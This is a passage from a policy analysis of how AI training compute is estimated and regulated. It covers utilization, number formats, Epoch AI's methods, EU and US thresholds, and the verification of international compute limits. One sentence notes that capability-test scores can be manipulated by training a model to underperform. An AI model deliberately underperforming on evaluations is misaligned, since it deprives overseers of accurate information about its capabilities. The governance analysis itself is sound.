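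The rule on precision is to count every operation equally, whatever its number format, so an FP8 run gets no discount. The rule doesn't specify which peak throughput to use, but the choice doesn't matter as long as the developer calculated utilization against the same one. DeepSeek's 39% utilization is a share of the BF16 peak, so multiplying it by the FP8 peak would double the estimate.

One of the Commission's examples shows how wrong an assumed utilization can be. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, the annex takes 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50% utilization and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the annex's other formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The most for any other model in the annex is 36 trillion. Training the small model on 36 trillion tokens would take only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilization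 of 16%. Either the model ran far below 50%, or some of the chip-hours went to other work. Either way, the estimate is probably at least three times too high.

### What the Joint Research Centre's study recommends

Erben and colleagues wrote their report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it gives their own views, not the Commission's. They prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's secrets. Cloud providers can check the number of chips and hours without seeing the model. They give 20% to 60% as the normal range of MFU, which alone allows a threefold difference, so they ask developers to keep utilization logs, the chips' specifications and the peak throughput for the format used. For very large clusters they would accept averages, since individual logs from 100,000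 chips would be unwieldy.

Like the Commission, they count operations equally in every format, but they treat extreme cases less consistently. For BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights, they suggest that the factor of 6 in the architecture-based formula could fall to 0.16. They base this number on the energy used per operation, which is about 38 times lower, rather than on the number of operations. By that reasoning, FP8 should also get a discount, though a smaller one.

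Erben and colleagues advise using the peak throughput of the smallest format when jobs in different formats share the same chips, because monitoring tools can't separate the jobs' utilization. On an H100, that could double the estimate for a BF16 run. But they also recommend estimating compute by both methods and taking the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate. If one method gives 0.8 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.3 × 10²⁵, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10²⁵.

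Using both methods is also a weaker check than it looks. MFU already contains the FLOP per token, divided by the chips' peak. The hardware-based formula multiplies by the peak again, so the peak cancels:

**chips × time × peak × MFU = tokens × FLOP per token**

The right-hand side is the architecture-based estimate. If the developer has miscounted the FLOP per token, both results contain the same error, so they agree perfectly. Such a miscount nearly tripled the reported MFU of one job in Pedersen and colleagues' data, and comparing the two methods wouldn't have revealed it. The check works only if utilization comes from a separate source.

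Erben and colleagues suggest energy use as another check on compute estimates, but it doesn't show which number format was used. Patel and Nishball's H100s drew about the same power in FP8 as in BF16, so someone reading an electricity meter can confirm that 3,000 chips ran for 100 days but can't tell whether they performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How Epoch AI estimates closed models

Epoch AI maintains the database that many researchers use for training compute. According to *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, Epoch uses the architecture-based method whenever it has the details, because the alternative usually requires guessing utilization. If it has to guess, it takes a value from comparable models of the same period, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. If the developer doesn't state the number format, Epoch often infers that too. For example, it assumed that OpenAI's ImageGPT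 used 16-bit numbers because a large company had trained the model in 2020.

Epoch attaches one of three confidence levels to each entry, and each stands for a 90% interval.

| Level | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | everything disclosed, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | within 10× | number format or use of the chip's matrix circuits also unclear |
| Speculative | within 31× | training time and hardware mostly guessed, as for GPT-4 |

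The 2.3× range in the 3,000-chip example fits within the narrowest of these, so an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be labeled "confident" even though the model's actual training compute could be above or below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Smaller formats could push the error beyond 3×. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B in NVFP4 on GB200s at 29% of the 4-bit peak, which equals 116% of the BF16 peak. An analyst who assumed BF16 and the usual 30% to 50% utilization would underestimate that run's compute by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9. If most developers moved to 4-bit training without announcing it, hardware-based estimates would miss part of the industry's growth in training compute.

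Training compute estimates for some closed models barely depend on utilization. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ and marks the figure as speculative. Epoch reasons that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP because it is larger and later than Claude Sonnet 3.5, which probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵. ByteDance's Doubao-pro gets a "high-precision" label on the same list because Epoch had its parameter count and dataset size.

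Epoch can also estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models whose compute is known. Throughput gains don't bias this method, but algorithmic progress does. A model with unusually good training data or architecture looks as if it had used more compute than it did. Epoch tries to limit the problem by comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency.

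### Two worked cases

Denain and Wu's analysis, which Epoch published in March 2026, shows how Epoch handles utilization when it affects the result. They worked in the opposite direction, from FLOP to the cost of a run, which means dividing by MFU. They assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% for pretraining, a 2.3-fold range. This is lower than Epoch's usual range because they assumed H800s, which have less bandwidth than H100s. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of utilization and price, applying one MFU to all the models in each draw because they thought utilization depended mostly on market conditions. Using a shared MFU is sensible because errors shared by every model don't average out.

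Errors can easily enter such estimates, as two of their inputs show. The main text gives the MFU of reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and learns from their scores, as 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the same training FLOP costs about three times as much with the appendix's range. For the one model trained in FP8, they use a peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's slower PCIe version of the chip. Their BF16 figure of 989 matches the faster version, whose FP8 peak is 1,979. Using the faster version for both would lower that model's estimated cost by 24%. Neither problem is likely to overturn their conclusion that final runs are a minority of spending.

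Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls "often vague". Those hours would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% to 50% of the BF16 peak, or 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 39.5% of the FP8 peak. The total would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if half the hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% of the BF16 peak and the rest to pretraining at 40%.

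All of these are more than twenty times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so Grok 4 is above it despite the uncertainty. The uncertainty matters much more for measuring how fast training compute is growing. Reinforcement learning may also make a single assumed utilization less reliable than it used to be. Analyzing why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI found that developers had expanded this later phase of training much faster than pretraining.

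### What disclosure would fix

The table shows how far different disclosures would narrow the 3,000-chip example, still using Patel and Nishball's measurements from 2024.

| What the outsider learns besides chips and days | Possible training FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The run used BF16 | 0.87 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| The run used FP8 | 1.5 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| MFU was 39.5%, peak not stated | 1.0 or 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
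| Active parameters and tokens | one figure, plus a small correction for attention |

Real runs vary more than this. At the 21% MFU that Beam's developers reported, the same chips would perform only 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16.

Active parameters and training tokens are the most useful figures to disclose, because compute estimates based on them don't depend on utilization or number format. They are also the figures developers most want to keep secret, although a developer could give them to a regulator in confidence. Disclosing the number format reveals much less and can sometimes settle the question, as it would here for FP8, but that disclosure alone would have made the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 worse.

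A published MFU helps only if the developer says which peak it used and whether it counted recomputation. Average TFLOP/s per chip would be clearer because it doesn't depend on a peak. For DeepSeek-V3, we can multiply 385 TFLOP/s per chip by 2.79 million chip-hours to get 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without knowing the number format.

Hardware counters, which record how busy a chip's circuits were, would provide the independent check that comparing the two methods does not. They don't depend on anyone's count of the FLOP per token, so they could have exposed the error in Pedersen and colleagues' data. But they include recomputed operations, which the Commission leaves out, so those have to be subtracted. A counter that gives the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits were busy also has to be corrected for clock speed. On the power-limited H100 that Pedersen and colleagues measured, 54% of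 cycles corresponds to only 40% of the specified peak.

### Which errors remain with full logs

A developer with complete logs knows its chips, hours, number formats and tokens, which eliminates the 2.3× range and the problem of dividing a company's capacity among its models. The remaining errors are mostly smaller. Including attention raises Erben and colleagues' figure for Llama 3.1 405B by about 7%, from 3.8 to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the correction is larger for small models and very long texts. Applying the MFU of steady running to a whole run overstates the total, and would do so by 17% for Beam. Miscounting the FLOP per token can cause a far larger error, but a developer can find and correct it.

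The hardest question for a well-informed developer is which computation to count toward the model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data the developer discards, unless the data is public. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude the compute for synthetic data that could also train other models. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model in the example used another model of that size to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best trillion for training. Generating the 10 trillion tokens takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. This raises the model's training compute from 8.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's definition, but leaves it unchanged under Erben and colleagues' definition.

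## Do these gains weaken compute thresholds and limits?

Whether faster software weakens a compute rule depends on what the rule limits. A faster kernel doesn't change whether a given model exceeds a threshold on total training FLOP, but it lets developers reach that threshold sooner and at lower cost. If the rule instead limits the number of chips or their peak speed, the same kernel lets a developer do more training without breaking the limit.

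### Thresholds in current laws

The provider of a model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

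None of these totals depends on how fast the chips ran. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that one of the main advantages of regulating by training compute is that the thresholds are hard to evade. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer can lower the total only by accepting a less capable model.

Software can undermine a threshold set in dollars more directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour and the speeds that Patel and Nishball measured on H100s, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $165 million with the BF16 code from January 2024 and $71 million with the FP8 code from December 2024. Faster software could therefore have exempted the same model from the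 law. Later amendments replaced the cost condition with a revenue test like California's.

### What 10,000 chips can do

Ten thousand H100s have a combined BF16 peak of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The table applies Patel and Nishball's speeds to a cluster of that size. They measured those speeds on 128 chips, so the table's figures are somewhat optimistic for 10,000.

| Format and software | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | FLOP in a year |
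|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, January 2024 | 34 days | $16.5 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16, December 2024 | 22 days | $10.4 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, December 2024 | 15 days | $7.1 million | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Better software and a smaller number format together cut the cost of reaching the EU's threshold by 57%. More developers could then afford to cross it, but anyone who did would still have used 10²⁵ FLOP and would have the same duties. A cap of 10,000 chips per cluster would have weakened in a different way, because the same chips could do 2.3 times as much training per year (last column).

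Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, using a price of $1.80 per H100-hour that they call optimistic. Their figure implies about 714 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 72% of the BF16 peak but only 36% of the FP8 peak. Hardly any training run reaches 72% of the BF16 peak, so the cost estimate was too low for the BF16 code of the time. It was about right for good FP8 code a few months later.

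Over longer periods, newer chips lower the cost too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of FLOP a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls by about 28% a year if software keeps utilization constant on the new chips.

### Limits in proposed international agreements

Proposals for international agreements go further than current law and often restrict hardware as well as training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set numerical limits, namely those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification methods and don't specify limits.

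| Proposal | Total training FLOP | Processing speed or chips |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | ban above 10²⁵ | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | monitoring above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | licence above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | licence above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

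Miotti and colleagues' two bans show how a speed limit can matter more than a limit on the total. If inspectors applied the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s limit to a training cluster's BF16 peak, the cluster could have about 10,000 H100s. It would take 9.4 years to reach the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP at the speeds of January 2024, but 4.1 years with the FP8 code of December 2024. The speed limit would therefore delay a determined developer less than half as long, even though the chips and the agreement's text were the same.

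The same applies to small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take 5.9 years to reach their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP with the slowest software in the table and 2.5 years with the fastest. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, in 22 days with the slowest software and 9 days with the fastest. The chip limit therefore can't enforce the 10²² FLOP limit by itself, even with the slowest software.

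Peak chip speed limits these gains. However good the software, 10,000 H100s can't perform more than 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year in BF16 or 6.2 × 10²⁶ in FP8. An agreement's designers could set the chip limit by assuming that everyone runs at peak speed. That limit would hold against any future kernel, but it would be several times stricter than today's software requires.

### Checking a limit by counting chip-hours

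Inspectors who can't see a developer's code face the same choice between assuming typical or maximum speeds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", where a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

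To rule out an undeclared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors must account for enough chip-hours that the rest could not complete one, and that share depends on how fast they assume the chips run. Such a run takes 8.3 million chip-hours on H100s using BF16 code from January 2024, or 1.4 million at the chips' full FP8 peak. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 91% of them at the BF16 speed and 98.4% at the FP8 peak. With 10,000 GB300s at their 4-bit peak, they would have to account for 99.8%.

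Inspectors could narrow this by rerunning some of the declared jobs to measure how fast the declared code is, a method Scher and Thiergart also discuss. But a developer who wanted to cheat could keep its fastest kernels out of those jobs, so inspectors who want to be certain have to use the peak.

Hidden data centres are even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, unless someone is deliberately hiding the site. Smaller sites lack the distinctive cooling equipment, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. In the data they rely on, an automatic satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it.

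A training run that needed 10,000 H100s with the January 2024 code would need only about 4,300 with FP8 and the December code. The smaller facility would draw less than half the power and be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this kind of decline in detectability to better algorithms, better hardware and training methods that work over slow connections. Faster software has the same effect as better hardware because it lets a given run fit in a smaller facility. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

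### Should a 4-bit operation count in full?

The Commission treats all number formats equally, even though a 4-bit operation moves an eighth as much data as a 32-bit one and needs far simpler circuits. For a threshold meant to track what a model can do, the relevant difference between formats is how much the model learns from each operation.

By that measure the discount should be small. If a 4-bit run needs 13% more tokens to reach the same loss, as in an earlier example, 10²⁵ FLOP in 4-bit training is worth about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16, so counting all operations equally is slightly too strict on low precision. Weighting operations by their number of bits would be much too lenient, because each 4-bit operation would count as only a quarter of a BF16 one. NVIDIA's recipe leaves about 15% of the multiplications in BF16, so a developer using it could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations before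 the weighted total reached 10²⁵. The resulting model would match one trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16.

The EU's threshold has a smaller gap, because it mentions only floating-point operations. Training in FP8 or NVFP4 counts, since both are floating-point formats, but on a literal reading, training in integer formats might not. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader term "operations" for this reason, and the American laws avoid the problem by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

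US export controls on chips do weight by bits. Since October 2023 they have used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

The calculation uses the peak without sparsity, and the format with the highest result. These are approximate values for three of NVIDIA's chips.

| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in 4-bit |
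|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | no 4-bit circuits |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The October 2023 controls apply to any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A January 2026 US rule on sales to China also uses TPP and adds a cutoff at 21,000, between the TPPs of the H100 and the GB200.

TPP stays the same when a chip does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's TPP by leaving out fast low-precision circuits. But those circuits do speed up training. Training on the B200 was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, while the chip's unweighted peak was four times as high and its TPP was unchanged. TPP therefore understates what 4-bit circuits add for training, and the unweighted peak overstates it by more.

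A limit on computing speed can be hard to apply if it doesn't specify a number format. The US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. It takes about 40,000 GB300s to reach that speed in BF16, but fewer than 7,000 in 4-bit arithmetic. Specifying BF16 would remove the ambiguity, though developers could then train in smaller formats and do more computation under the same limit.

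Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would restrict the speed and precision of the chips themselves. A chip that could only calculate in BF16 would rule out any gain from smaller formats, though better kernels could still make training more efficient.

### How much the gains matter for FLOP thresholds

Throughput gains don't help anyone evade a FLOP threshold, but they could still weaken political support for it. As training gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, including some whom legislators never meant to regulate. Oversight gets more expensive, and the affected companies complain. If the regulator responds by raising the threshold, models between the old and new thresholds escape scrutiny, although they are just as capable as before.

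According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expects a draft US safety bill written by Anthropic to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The article says the draft treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks adds that this threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models.

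A well-funded startup can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs $7 million to $17 million in compute, but faster software is only a minor reason for the hundredfold gap. Heim and Koessler estimate that the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year, which produces a factor of 100 in 3.3 years. Keeping MFU level on new chips requires throughput gains of roughly 7% to 26% a year, or 5% to 17% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If a single switch to a smaller format made training 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, it would account for another 6% to 12% of the hundredfold gap on the same scale. Most of the rest comes from larger clusters, longer runs and better chips. A revenue test would also exempt most startups, no matter how cheap training became.

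Better algorithms are a more serious problem for these thresholds, because they let a model below the line match the capability of earlier models above it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later, and a regulator who looked only at total training FLOP would miss the later model. At the H100 prices above, the compute cost of that capability would fall from $16.5 million to about $360,000, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 20 and the faster FP8 software a factor of 2.3.

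Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should only be a first filter. It should identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards they need. The AI Act partly works this way, since the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler also think a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, and perhaps more slowly, because society may get better at handling a given capability. For example, AI may help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers.

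This is a good answer to the complaint that too many models cross the threshold, because examining a harmless model mostly just takes time and money. It is less convincing for capable models below the threshold, which the filter never picks out. The AI Act has a second route for these models, though it depends on someone noticing them. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page.

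That defence doesn't apply to the proposed international bans. Two of the proposals would make crossing 10²⁷ FLOP itself a violation, with no later evaluation to correct a badly set limit. Those limits have to be about right from the start, and they are supported by hardware limits, which faster software weakens most.

### Effective compute as an alternative

A regulator could try to correct for better algorithms by setting the threshold in effective compute. Heim and Koessler define effective compute relative to an earlier model. For example, a new model would have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 if matching the new model's test loss with GPT-4's methods would have taken four times GPT-4's training compute. They advise against using the measure in regulation for now.

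The main difficulty with thresholds based on model performance is choosing what to measure. Test loss improves smoothly with compute and is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what people can do with the model. Scores on capability tests are more closely related to the actual risk, but they can jump suddenly, and a developer can manipulate them, for example by training a model to underperform. Scores also depend on when in development the developer runs the tests and which prompting methods it allows.

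Effective compute is also harder to determine before training than FLOP, because it depends on how well the finished model performs, and forecasts of that are unreliable. A developer can calculate training FLOP from its plans, so a regulator can require better security from the first day of a run. Outsiders would need details of the model to check an estimate of effective compute.

Published rates of algorithmic progress give an idea of how large the errors could be. At the 2.1× a year from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, three years of progress would turn 10²⁵ FLOP into about 9 × 10²⁵ of effective compute. At the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues found, the result would be about 2 × 10²⁷. The two results differ by a factor of 23, ten times the range that different software and formats produced in the earlier 3,000-chip example.

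Effective compute wouldn't solve the problem of falling costs either. Better kernels would let developers reach a threshold in effective compute sooner, just as they do with an ordinary FLOP threshold. Heim and Koessler think the measure is most useful inside companies, which have the data to calculate it and can use it to decide when to pause and test a model during training.

### Article 51(3) and the Commission's review

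The AI Act includes a procedure for updating its 10²⁵ threshold as it goes out of date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The grounds given are technological developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

Heim and Koessler call the phrase "hardware efficiency" ambiguous and suspect a misunderstanding. More efficient chips make 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper without making a model trained with that much compute any riskier, and the same is true of better kernels. It isn't clear whether kernels would count as "hardware efficiency", since they are software that makes better use of hardware. The Commission could probably cite them anyway, because the words "such as" show that the listed developments are only examples.

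If a compute threshold is meant to keep covering models with a given capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But if it is meant to keep the number of regulated developers manageable, cheaper FLOP are a reason to raise it, whether the savings come from chips, kernels or smaller formats. Better algorithms can also be a reason to raise it, because they let more developers build capable models.

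The Act's definition supports a higher threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler interpret as a standard that changes as models advance. They suggest that a threshold could follow the frontier automatically, for instance by being set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, the figure that California and New York already use.

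Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold along with giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

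An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. The AI Act amendments that entered into force in July postponed many other duties but left the systemic-risk obligations on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

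The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and security. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation, but it doesn't appear to have published such an act as of early December 2026, so this power has had little practical effect so far.

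The February note also listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, though LexisNexis says it was uncertain whether that ruled out adoption in 2026. Those criteria include a model's parameters, training data and number of users, and the Commission relies on them to designate models that the FLOP threshold misses. A delay would make it harder for the Commission to deal with capable models that stay below 10²⁵ FLOP because of better algorithms.
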